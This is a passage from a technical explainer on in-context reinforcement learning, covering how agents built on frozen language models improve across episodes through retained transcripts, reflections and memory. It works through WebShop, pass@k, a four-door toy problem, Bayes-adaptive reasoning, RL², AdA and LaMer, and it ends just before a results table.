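# In-context reinforcement learning across episodes: retained transcripts, written reflections and skill libraries

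## Episodes, resets and where a system can store what it learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards how to act in an environment. Usually, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the agent's neural network after a batch of attempts. In-context reinforcement learning does not change those numbers. The agent improves because its input on the next attempt includes something from earlier ones, such as a log of its actions, a note about a mistake or a piece of code that worked. Large language models are well suited to this because they can read this material as ordinary text.

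### One task, run many times

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), for example, simulates an online shop with about 1.18 million real products from Amazon and 12,087 written instructions. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts on a search page and has to find such a pair, choose the right options and press "Buy".

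The *state* is the environment's current situation. In WebShop, it is the open page, which can be the search page, a list of results, a product page or a page with further details. An *observation* is what the agent receives, and it can be incomplete. Each product has attributes, such as "waterproof", that the environment uses for scoring but does not show, so the agent has to infer them from titles and descriptions. An *action* is a single move. On the search page the agent types a query, and on every other page it presses a button.

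The *reward* is a number that the environment gives for what the agent has done. WebShop gives only one, between 0 and 1, at the moment of purchase:

$$\text{reward} = \text{type factor} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price point}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The price point is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The type factor lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, such as plant-based meat instead of butter. The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price, so the maximum is four points. A waterproof, soft-soled pair for 80 dollars in plain black earns 3/4. Only a reward of 1 counts as success, but any product that meets all the requirements earns it.

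Many environments also give rewards along the way. The *return* is the sum of all rewards over the whole run, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, given what it observes and remembers. For an agent built on a language model, the policy amounts to a set of probabilities for the next action, given the text in the model's context.

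One run at the task, from the search page to the purchase, is an *episode*. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, compares episodes to plays of a game or trips through a maze. An episode can also end without a purchase if the agent runs out of actions. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents learn from failed attempts, allows 15 actions per episode in WebShop. After an episode, a *reset* puts the environment back in its starting state. The agent is on the search page again, and the wrong sneakers it bought are back in stock. It cannot resume the failed run from a promising page halfway through. Real shops cannot be reset, which is one reason to do this research in simulated ones.

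A reset restores the environment, and the designer decides whether the agent starts afresh too. If the agent keeps nothing and its network stays the same, its fifth attempt at the sneakers has the same chance of success as its first. If it keeps something, later attempts can benefit from earlier ones, and the series of attempts is called a *trial* in meta-reinforcement learning.

### Weights and context

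There are two places where an agent built on a language model can keep what it learns. One is the *weights*, the learned numbers of the network. The other is the *context*, the text that the model has before it while it produces its output. Bai and colleagues write the choice of an action as

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \rho, C, h)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *x* for the task, ρ for the public rules of the environment, *C* for whatever the designer has carried over from earlier attempts and *h* for the events of the current episode so far. A change to θ alters the agent's behaviour, and so does a change to *C*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws its boundary at the same point, between agents that update their parameters through costly computation and agents that only condition on additional context, such as a history of actions and observations.

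A policy-gradient method changes the weights. The training algorithm lets the current policy run several episodes of the same task and compares their rewards. Say that four attempts at the sneakers earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Their average, 0.75, can serve as a baseline, which leaves the best attempt with a score of +0.25, the middle two with 0 and the worst with −0.25. For each weight, the algorithm works out which small change would make the actions of an attempt likelier. It moves the weights that way for the attempt above the baseline and the opposite way for the attempt below it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the rule for REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this family:

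$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s)$$

Δθ is the change to the weights, *N* is the number of attempts from the starting state *s*, *a*ᵢ is what the agent did in attempt *i*, *R*ᵢ is the reward for it, and *b* is the baseline. The term with ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes *a*ᵢ more likely. The sum gives only a noisy estimate of the direction that increases reward, so this kind of training needs many episodes. The algorithm can discard the episodes afterwards, because their effect is now in the weights. The new weights affect every later task, including tasks unrelated to sneakers.

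Learning in context changes *C* and leaves θ fixed. Suppose the agent earned 0.75 because it bought the sneakers in plain black. The next context might contain the transcript of that attempt with its reward, or just a line of advice to select black and blue before buying, and the model may now press the colour button it passed over before. In one WebShop case from Bai and colleagues, an agent had to buy a make-up foundation in the shade MN4 and failed despite selecting the correct shade. For the second attempt, the agent was given text with advice to keep the shade but try a different product, and it succeeded. It needed only one failure, where a policy gradient would have needed many episodes. But removing the text from the context restores the old policy. Learning in context also has no built-in link to reward. A policy gradient points, on average, towards higher reward, whereas mistaken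 advice can change behaviour as readily as sound advice.

### The loop

A *frozen* model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. Systems that get a frozen model to improve between episodes have quite different components, but most run some version of the same loop.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Act | The frozen model, the task, the current observation and the episode so far | Actions, until the episode ends |
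| 2. Receive an outcome | The final state and action | A reward, or a bare success or failure |
| 3. Record | Observations, actions and outcome | A transcript |
| 4. Write | The transcript, sometimes with older ones | A lesson, a rule, program code or an unedited copy |
| 5. Store | The new entry and the existing store | An updated store |
| 6. Select | The store and the next task | The entries that go into the context |
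| 7. Act again | The same frozen model, the reset environment and the selected entries | A new episode, which leads back to step 2 |

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts nearly all of this into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the equation on the left, the agent receives an input *x*, reads from its memory *M* with a selection function ℛ, and acts in view of its goals *g*. In the equation on the right, an update function 𝒰 computes a new memory from the old memory, the action, the feedback *o* and the reward *r*. Du allows an update at every step, while many systems wait until the episode ends. *Evo-Memory* (2025), a benchmark for agents of this type, treats building the context as a separate component, because a system usually has to rearrange the selected entries to suit the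 task.

Most of the difficulty is in steps 4 to 6. Some systems just keep the raw transcript, while others have a model write a reflection, a short text about what went wrong. Whatever the form, the system has to choose what to store before later tasks are known, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out. A note that the third search result is waterproof helps only if the same instruction comes up again, but a note to check the colour before buying could help with thousands of other instructions.

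Du expects a well-designed update to merge duplicates, settle contradictions and sometimes delete entries, as well as add new ones. Even with a perfect store, the system can select the wrong entry, because the one most similar to the new input may not be the useful one. In Du's example, a user asks why something crashed. The agent needs the crash log from two sessions earlier, but a search for similar sentences may well miss it.

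Errors can persist because the last step feeds the first. The agent's decisions determine what enters the store, and the store shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can affect many later episodes. Because the weights never change, an earlier episode can influence a later one only through the selected text, so even a very useful lesson has no effect if step 6 fails to retrieve it.

Commercial products now use this loop. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives its model Claude a directory of files that persists between conversations. Claude checks the directory before it starts a task and edits the files as it works. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled review of past sessions that repeats the writing and storing steps over many transcripts at once. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, each run takes a memory store and 1 to 100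 past sessions and produces a separate, reorganised store, leaving the original unchanged.

### Counting success over several attempts

An agent is more likely to succeed at a task if it gets several attempts instead of one, even if it learns nothing between them. The usual measure of this effect is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p*, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that buys the right sneakers 30% of the time has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in six attempts.

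Since nobody knows *p* exactly, evaluators have to estimate it. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, take *n* samples, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

for each task before averaging over tasks. With three successes in ten samples, pass@2 comes to 53%. Putting the observed 30% straight into the simpler formula would give 51%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is too low on average. Both versions require, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, that each sample be an independent draw from the model's outputs.

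An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. *Hippo* (2026) reports results for an agent without memory on four websites from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. The agent succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. If it had a 64.3% chance of solving each task, eight independent attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Memory could help most on the tasks it almost never solved, because simply repeating them is of little use.

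With memory, the attempts are no longer independent and pass@k no longer describes them. The natural measure is then the share of tasks that the agent solves within *k* attempts made one after another, each with access to what the earlier ones left behind. If *p*ₜ is the chance that attempt *t* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the probability of success within *k* attempts is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{k} (1 - p_t)$$

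Memory helps by raising *p*ₜ on later attempts. The sneaker buyer has a 30% chance of success on its first attempt, and if that chance never changes, it has an 88% chance of succeeding within six attempts. A good note that raises the chance to 40% on each of the last five attempts increases the total to about 95%. A misleading note that keeps the agent on the wrong product, and cuts the chance on each of those five attempts to 10%, lowers the total to 59%.

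Experiments have found large differences between independent and successive attempts when the number of attempts is the same. On one benchmark of 28 tasks in *Seq@K* (2026), independent sampling solved at most about 14%, while the model Claude Opus 4.7 reached 50% in five successive attempts with feedback. The benchmark is small, and the later attempts had feedback on earlier failures, which the independent ones lacked. *ReAPO* (2026) found a smaller difference when it tested a small open model on competition mathematics. Independent attempts did slightly better when only a handful of answers were allowed. When many were allowed, pairs of attempts in which the second followed a failed first matched the success rate of 2,048 independent answers while using about 1.7 times fewer answers.

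Seeing a failure can also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models tend to repeat an action they have just seen fail, because the failed action itself is in their context. A model in that position would do better with no record of the attempt, or with an edited one.

A rising success rate over successive attempts is therefore poor evidence of learning, since extra chances alone would produce some of the rise. *Memory-free retry* controls for this by giving the same frozen model the same number of attempts but no information from earlier ones. Bai and colleagues also use the same first attempt for every method they compare, so the agents with and without memory start from the same failure on each task.

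## When retained history makes several episodes one learning process

A prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors. An agent can open one door per episode, after which the reset closes the door and leaves the prize where it was. An agent that keeps no history and opens a door at random has a 1/4 chance each time, so it finds the prize within three episodes with probability 1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 0.578. An agent that remembers its failures never reopens an empty door, so it finds the prize within three episodes with probability 0.75.

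Both agents face the same room and have the same number of attempts. They differ only in what information they can use to choose a door.

### A policy that depends on earlier episodes

Let *h* again stand for the current episode so far, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on for the complete transcripts of earlier ones. In episode *e*, the forgetful agent and the remembering agent choose their actions like this:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h) \qquad\qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_{e-1}, h)$$

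*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents in the form on the right, where the context window contains all earlier episodes of the task.

An agent without memory has to randomise, because if it always opened the same door, three episodes would be worth no more than one. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) found this problem in a guessing game. Their agent saw a picture of an item of clothing and guessed its label until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard training method produced a policy with one fixed answer per picture, so on new pictures the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. An agent that tried the labels in order of confidence did better, and Ghosh and colleagues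 show that this process of elimination is the best possible policy for the game. Although their guesses were steps within a single episode and the door openings are separate episodes, the two games have the same structure for an agent that remembers.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, call a long history-conditioned policy an "algorithm". The word makes sense in light of a definition from Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. For them, a reinforcement learning algorithm is a function *f* that takes the data gathered so far, *D*, and returns a policy. A history-conditioned policy does the same job. If we hold the earlier transcripts fixed, what remains is a policy for the next episode:

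$$\pi(a \mid D, h) = \pi_{f(D)}(a \mid h), \qquad D = (\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{e-1})$$

With an empty *D*, the remembering agent opens each of the four doors with probability 1/4. Once *D* contains a failure at door 2, the agent follows a new policy with the same weights, opening doors 1, 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each.

Laskin and colleagues specify that the history must be long enough to span learning updates, for example by reaching across episodes. A policy that looks back only a few steps also depends on history, but it no longer has access to the previous attempt once the next one is under way. When they trained versions of their network with different context sizes, the first signs of learning appeared at a context of roughly one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

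### The task as the hidden part of one long problem

After a reset, the room looks exactly as it did at the start. The agent does not know where the prize is, and the prize stays in the same place across episodes. This makes the series of episodes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent's observations do not reveal the full state.

In Beck and colleagues' construction, the full state consists of the task's identity and the agent's current situation within the task. The agent observes its situation, its previous action and the reward for that action, but never the identity of the task. When an episode ends, the situation returns to a starting state while the task stays the same. A reset is then another step of the environment, and the whole trial is a single episode of the larger problem. The agent's memory has to last as long as the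 task does. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), for instance, the agent keeps its internal state through every reset and returns it to a blank starting value only when a new task begins.

Since the agent cannot see the task, the best it can do is hold a belief about it, meaning a probability for each task it might be facing. Bayes' rule updates this belief after every observation:

$$b_t(M) = p(M \mid \tau_{:t})$$

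Here *M* is a possible task and τ with the subscript :*t* is everything the agent has experienced up to step *t*, across all episodes. The four-door room has four possible tasks, one for each location of the prize, and each starts with probability 1/4. After the agent finds one door empty, the other three tasks each have probability 1/3. After it finds a second empty, the remaining two each have probability 1/2. The chance of success is therefore 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second if the first failed, and 1/2 on the third if the first two failed. The probability of finding the prize within three attempts is 1 − (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.75, as before.

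Adding the belief to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one in which the agent knows everything relevant to its next choice. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) traces this *Bayes-adaptive* view back to work by Richard Bellman in 1956. The planning horizon can cover a whole trial, which is *N* × *H* steps for *N* episodes of *H* steps each. The best policy, called Bayes-optimal, gathers information only to the extent that it helps increase expected total reward within that horizon.

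Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid where the agent has to find a hidden goal and returns to the starting corner every 15 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the cells that could still contain the goal. From the second episode on, it does as well as an agent that knew the location all along. A common shortcut is to pick one possible location at random, walk straight to it, and pick again from the locations that remain. An agent using this shortcut also remembers every failure, but it revisits cells on the way and takes six episodes to reach the same level. Remembering every failure is therefore not enough to make exploration efficient. This difference doesn't appear in the four-door room, because an agent that can open only one door per episode has no route to plan.

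*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) explains that an agent can act optimally given only the current state and its belief about the task. A short note can therefore, in principle, replace a long record if it preserves everything the record reveals about the task. In the four-door room, a list of the empty doors works as well as the full transcripts.

Exact calculation of this kind is feasible only for the smallest problems, and a language model that reads its old transcripts need not do anything like it. The Bayes-adaptive view describes the agent's problem and gives the best performance any agent could achieve, which is 0.75 in the four-door room. It does not determine how close a given agent comes to that.

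### Three conditions

Talk of agents that "learn across episodes" can refer to any of three conditions:

- *Carry-over*: something from an earlier episode reaches a later one and affects what the agent does there.
- *Improvement*: the content of what was carried over changes the agent's behaviour for the better, at least on average.
- *Cross-episode credit*: training or selection favours behaviour in an earlier episode because of results in a later one.

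Carry-over alone is a weak condition. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, provide a way to measure it. They calculate how much information an agent's observations in one window of time contribute to its actions in another. For the first two episodes in the four-door room, the measure reduces to

$$I(O_1; A_2 \mid A_1)$$

which is the information that the first result, *O*₁, gives about the second choice of door, *A*₂, for someone who already knows the first choice, *A*₁. The forgetful agent scores 0. The remembering agent scores 0.81 bits, because it stays with a door that held the prize and leaves one that was empty, so that its second choice reveals the first result. Now imagine an agent with the opposite habit, which leaves the prize and returns to the empty door. It also scores 0.81 bits, yet it finds the prize within three episodes only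 25% of the time. Its past affects its behaviour just as strongly, and makes it worse.

Carry-over and improvement are enough to make several episodes one learning process, because the agent's success in the third episode then depends on what the first two revealed. Cross-episode credit is not necessary. In ordinary weight training, a policy-gradient method can score each episode by its own reward alone, and a network that improves over thousands of such episodes has still learned from them. The same standard should apply to an agent that learns in its context.

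The remembering agent in the four-door room does not need cross-episode credit either. Even if it cares only about the prize in the current episode, it opens whichever door is most likely to hide the prize, which rules out the doors it found empty. Laskin and colleagues' network similarly improved from episode to episode on new tasks, although they trained it only to predict the next action in the training records of other agents, with no reward for later success.

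What cross-episode credit adds is a shared objective. If *G*ₑ is the return of episode *e* and the trial has *T* episodes, the quantity to maximise changes from the return of one episode to the return of all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_e] \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_T]$$

The two objectives favour different behaviour when gathering information takes time away from the task. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. If its first few episodes do not count towards its score, the robot should search every drawer and the pantry before it cooks anything. If every episode counts, it may do better to look for utensils while the water boils. A robot trained on each episode separately has no incentive to accept a worse meal in one episode so that it can cook a better one in the next. It is a separate question whether training on whole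 trials gives a policy goals that span a whole trial.

If the environment resets completely and the agent forgets everything between episodes, cross-episode credit adds only noise, because nothing the agent does in the first episode can affect the second. When the agent does retain something, such credit can teach it to make better use of what it retains. Lin and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model on five games, rewarding one for success in single episodes and the other for the number of successes in a trial of three episodes. They tested both on games that neither had seen. In the third episode of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the model trained on whole trials succeeded 59% of the time and the model trained on single episodes 21%, compared with 27% before any training. In a maze the gap was smaller, 55% to 45%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward,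 since only the model trained on whole trials had practice in reading its earlier episodes.

### Swapping the notes

The difference between carry-over and improvement suggests a test. Before each attempt, we replace the agent's notes with notes of the same length and format from another room. If the agent was learning from its own earlier episodes, its advantage should disappear. The table gives exact values for the four-door room. The last column counts every prize, because an agent that has found the right door can return to it.

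| What the agent has before it | Chance of finding the prize within three episodes | Average number of prizes in three episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No notes, opens a random door | 0.578 | 0.75 |
| Its own notes | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Notes from an unrelated room, a new one each time | 0.578 | 0.75 |
| Its own notes, with "prize" and "empty" reversed | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If an advantage remains after the swap, it must come from something other than room-specific information in the notes. Any extra text may lead the model to reason for longer, or the notes may contain general advice that suits every room. The test also needs the row without notes, which is memory-free retry, because if false notes do harm, comparing only true and false notes exaggerates the value of the true ones.

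Reversing the outcomes is a narrower test of whether the agent uses its rewards. The two tests can give different results in language models. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that transcripts from a different task removed the gain, while reversed rewards barely reduced it. Such a model benefits from its earlier attempts, so it is fair to call this learning, but the evidence doesn't support calling it reinforcement learning.

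### Hard cases

A transcript can sit in the context without affecting the agent's actions. In the formula above, *f* then returns the same policy whatever *D* contains. Stored history counts as carry-over here only if it changes the policy, and a system with a large memory may fail even this condition. In a partial case, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* that one agent did worse on web tasks without its stored lessons, but about as well when meaningless characters replaced them. Little of the benefit came from the lessons' content, so the improvement condition fails.

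Best-of-*k* sampling makes *k* independent attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one, so nothing carries over between attempts. In the four-door room, its probability of finding the prize within three attempts is 0.578, the same as the forgetful agent's. If a program around the model blocks every door that has already proved empty, the probability rises to 0.75. The memory is in the program rather than the model, so the learner is the two combined. Feeding the best attempt back into the context for another round would also carry information over.

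Lessons from a different task should be useless if the tasks have nothing in common, and they can do harm. An agent that trusts a note from another room and opens door 2 every time has only a 25% chance of finding the prize. But if the same person hides the prizes in every room and prefers the leftmost door, an agent that read notes from ten rooms would learn this preference and start with a better guess in the eleventh. The hidden part of the problem is now what the rooms share, and the learning process covers the whole series of rooms. The swap test still works, but the replacement notes have to come from a building where somebody else hides the prizes, because notes from a neighbouring room would contain the same lesson and the gain would remain.

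A person can also carry information from one episode to the next. Suppose a user closes a conversation in which the model opened door 2, starts a new one and types that door 2 is empty. The model has no memory of its own, but its behaviour improves because of what happened before, and false information from the user would remove the gain. The user writes, stores and selects the information, as software does in an automated system. The episodes therefore form one learning process, but the learner is the person and the model together. How much credit the model deserves depends on who worked out the lesson. If the user reports only the result, the model must infer what to do next, but if the user tells it to open door 3, it has very little left to work out.

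In the last case, a new model reads an old model's notes. The weights have changed, so no single frozen model acts in every episode. The formal picture still applies, because "use the old model for the first five episodes and the new one afterwards" is also a rule that turns histories into actions. The result depends on whether the new model can use the notes. Laskin and colleagues tried something similar when they filled their network's context with records from another learner, at stages from nearly random to nearly expert. The network improved from each starting point until it was close to optimal, and did so faster when the records were better. A network trained only on expert behaviour did little more than maintain the level of the records it received.

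*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that extends this to successive generations of agents. The best agent of each generation produces interactions that go into the next generation's context, and performance rises further than with a single generation. This is carry-over with improvement but without cross-episode credit, because each agent is chosen for its own score and not for what its successors achieve. If the newer model is also stronger, the right baseline is the same model without the old notes.

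## Meta-reinforcement learning over trials of several episodes

An agent that keeps its history may still use it poorly. Meta-reinforcement learning addresses this by training the agent on many trials, each with a different task, and scoring it on the return of the whole trial. Training has two loops. In the *inner loop*, the agent adapts to one task within a trial while its weights stay fixed. In the *outer loop*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights between trials so that the agent adapts better to later tasks.

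### Recurrent networks that learn in their hidden state

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the state of the environment, its previous action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It combines these with the old hidden state to compute a new one and choose the next action. The network keeps its hidden state between episodes of the same trial and resets it when a new trial starts.

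If the agent in the four-door room opens door 2 in its first episode and finds nothing, the zero reward changes the hidden state, and this changes the probability that the agent picks each door in the second episode. In an untrained network this change is arbitrary. The outer loop strengthens any tendency to avoid doors already found empty, because the agent wins more prizes over a trial when it avoids them. After enough trials, the weights encode a general procedure for eliminating doors, and the hidden state records which doors the agent has ruled out.

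Duan and colleagues tested the method on bandit problems, which are rows of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each pull is one episode. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a classical strategy for these problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network fell behind, with 438.9 wins to the Gittins index's 463.7. An identical network trained to imitate the Gittins index matched its performance, so the network could carry out the better strategy, but training in the outer loop had not produced it.

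In a harder test, the agent had to find a target in a maze from images alone, with two episodes per maze. When it succeeded, it took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and runs with other random starting weights did much worse.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed nearly the same design in parallel. When they removed the reward from the network's input, its performance on bandit problems fell to chance. Their agent therefore depended on its rewards, unlike the language models that gained almost as much from transcripts with reversed rewards.

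They also showed that the learned procedure closely fits its training tasks. Some of their agents trained on pairs of machines where a high chance of winning on one meant a low chance on the other. These agents did better on such pairs than an agent trained on unrelated machines, but worse when the machines were unrelated.

### Paying for information

In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the agent can give up some immediate reward to gain information. It makes five pulls on eleven machines. Nine of them always pay 1, and a target machine, different in every trial, pays 5. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which machine is the target. On the first pull, when the target is unknown, the eleventh machine pays 0.55 on average and any other machine pays 1.4. The trained agent pulled the eleventh machine once and then the target four times, for an average total of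 20.55. Thompson sampling, a standard strategy that acts on one randomly drawn possibility at a time, searched through the possible targets instead.

The same choice arises in the four-door room if we add an action, "inspect", that uses up an episode and earns no reward, but reveals where the prize is. The prize stays in the same place, and the agent plays all three episodes even after finding it. Let *g* be the *cross-episode discount*, a number from 0 to 1 by which a prize's value is multiplied for each episode the agent has to wait for it.

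| Plan | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open doors and remember | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 + 0.5*g* + 0.75*g*² |
| Inspect first | 0 | 1 | 1 | *g* + *g*² |

Inspecting is better when

$$g + g^2 > 0.25 + 0.5g + 0.75g^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g^2 + 2g - 1 > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g > \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$$

At *g* = 0.6, opening doors is worth 0.82 and inspecting first is worth 0.96. At *g* = 0, which is equivalent to training on single episodes, inspecting is worth nothing and opening a door is worth 0.25, so training makes inspection rarer. In a trial of two episodes, *g* has to exceed 0.5 for inspecting first to be worth more. Adding episodes beyond the third leaves the threshold at 0.41, because an agent that opens doors and remembers the results will also know where the prize is by the fourth episode.

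A high discount factor doesn't guarantee that training will find the better plan. Early in training, the agent hasn't learned to use what an inspection reveals. If it still opens doors at random, inspecting lowers its reward by 0.25 and brings no later gain, whatever the value of *g*. The outer loop may then make inspection less likely before the agent has learned to benefit from it.

*Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar failure in Krazy World, a grid where the square colours and the effects of moves change from task to task. An agent trained with RL² would find one rewarding square and stop exploring. In the paper's variant, E-RL², the first few episodes of a trial are exploratory. The network still receives the rewards from these episodes as input, but the weight update counts them as zero, so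 exploratory actions earn credit only through rewards in later episodes.

If we discard the rewards from the first episode in the four-door room, an early inspection no longer lowers the untrained agent's return. For an agent that can use the information, inspecting is better at any *g* above 0. E-RL² reached the best final score in Krazy World, although its results varied most at the start of training. Discarding rewards also leaves the outer loop with less to learn from. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this can be worthwhile when pursuing frequent immediate rewards would prevent exploration that leads to higher rewards later.

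### AdA and a very large set of tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the trial objective on a far larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with rules that turn objects into other objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some of these rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and it had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds on each task.

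AdA did better with more episodes on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks, and it kept improving in trials of up to 13 episodes. It improved about as fast as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks, though the players complained of lag. It failed a task that people could solve by using one object as a tool to move another, which its training tasks rarely involved.

The network architecture and the choice of training tasks were both essential. A transformer that attends directly to stored traces of earlier steps could adapt in this world, but a plain recurrent network could not. Choosing training tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked far better than choosing them at random.

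In trials of one episode, AdA matched an agent trained only on single episodes, so training on longer trials had not made it worse at tasks with only one chance. The comparison does not show whether AdA gives up reward in the first episode when more episodes follow.

### LaMer: reflections trained by later success

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applied the trial objective to language models with a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task, and the trial ends at the first success. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection that includes a plan for the next, then restarts from the same initial state with the earlier transcripts and reflections in its context.

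LaMer scores each action in two parts. The first is the return *G* from that step to the end of the current episode. The second adds the returns of later episodes, which the cross-episode discount *g* reduces:

$$G_{e,t} = \sum_{l=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,l-t}\, r_{e,l} \qquad\qquad C_{e,t} = G_{e,t} + \sum_{m=e+1}^{N} g^{\,m-e}\, G_{m,0}$$

Here *r* is the reward at step *l* of episode *e*, γ is the discount within an episode, *H* is the number of steps in an episode and *N* is the number of episodes. *C* is the total credit for the action at step *t*. Jiang and colleagues set *g* to 0.6 and gave a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. If we ignore the discount within episodes and the second attempt succeeds, each action in the failed first attempt gets a credit of 6. If only the third attempt succeeds, each action in the first attempt gets 3.6 and each action in the second gets 6. With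 training on single episodes, the actions in all these failed attempts would get 0.

The model writes its own reflections, so the algorithm can train them like any other output. It credits each reflection with the reward of the next attempt, which makes reflections that lead to success more likely. When the model is frozen, reward does not change how it writes its notes.

If the trial stops at the first success, the value of opening doors in the four-door room becomes 0.25 + 0.25*g* + 0.25*g*². The value of inspecting first is *g*, which is higher when *g* exceeds about 0.38. At *g* = 0.6, opening doors has a value of 0.49 and inspecting first has a value of 0.6. An agent that inspects first always fails on its first attempt and succeeds on its second. An agent that opens doors succeeds 25% of the time within one attempt, 50% within two and 75% within three.

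Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with training on single episodes, using the small open model Qwen3-4B and the same learning algorithm for both. For each task, LaMer ran eight trials of up to three attempts, and the single-episode method ran 24 independent attempts. They tested both methods on WebShop, MineSweeper, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

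| Environment | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single episodes | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Single episodes | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | Single episodes | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The model trained on single episodes gained little from further attempts. On MineSweeper boards where its first attempt failed, it succeeded on the second only 6% of the time, against 40% for LaMer. LaMer was worse on the first attempt in MineSweeper and WebShop, which both hide information that a failed attempt can uncover. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, LaMer did no worse on the first attempt. We would expect this pattern from the inspection example, but it did not hold for a second model. With Llama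 3.1 8B, LaMer was already ahead on the first attempt at MineSweeper, by 47.7% to 39.1%.

The single-episode model in the table had no memory of its failed attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper and fell slightly to 74.0% on WebShop. LaMer then led by 8, 14 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Part of that lead may be because LaMer had trained with such a memory and the single-episode model had not.

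Varying *g* gives more direct evidence about cross-episode credit, because every version gets the same practice. The best value was 0.6 on Sokoban and WebShop and 0.9 on MineSweeper, so more weight on later episodes is not always better.

Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of LaMer with different memories. These are their success rates, in percent:

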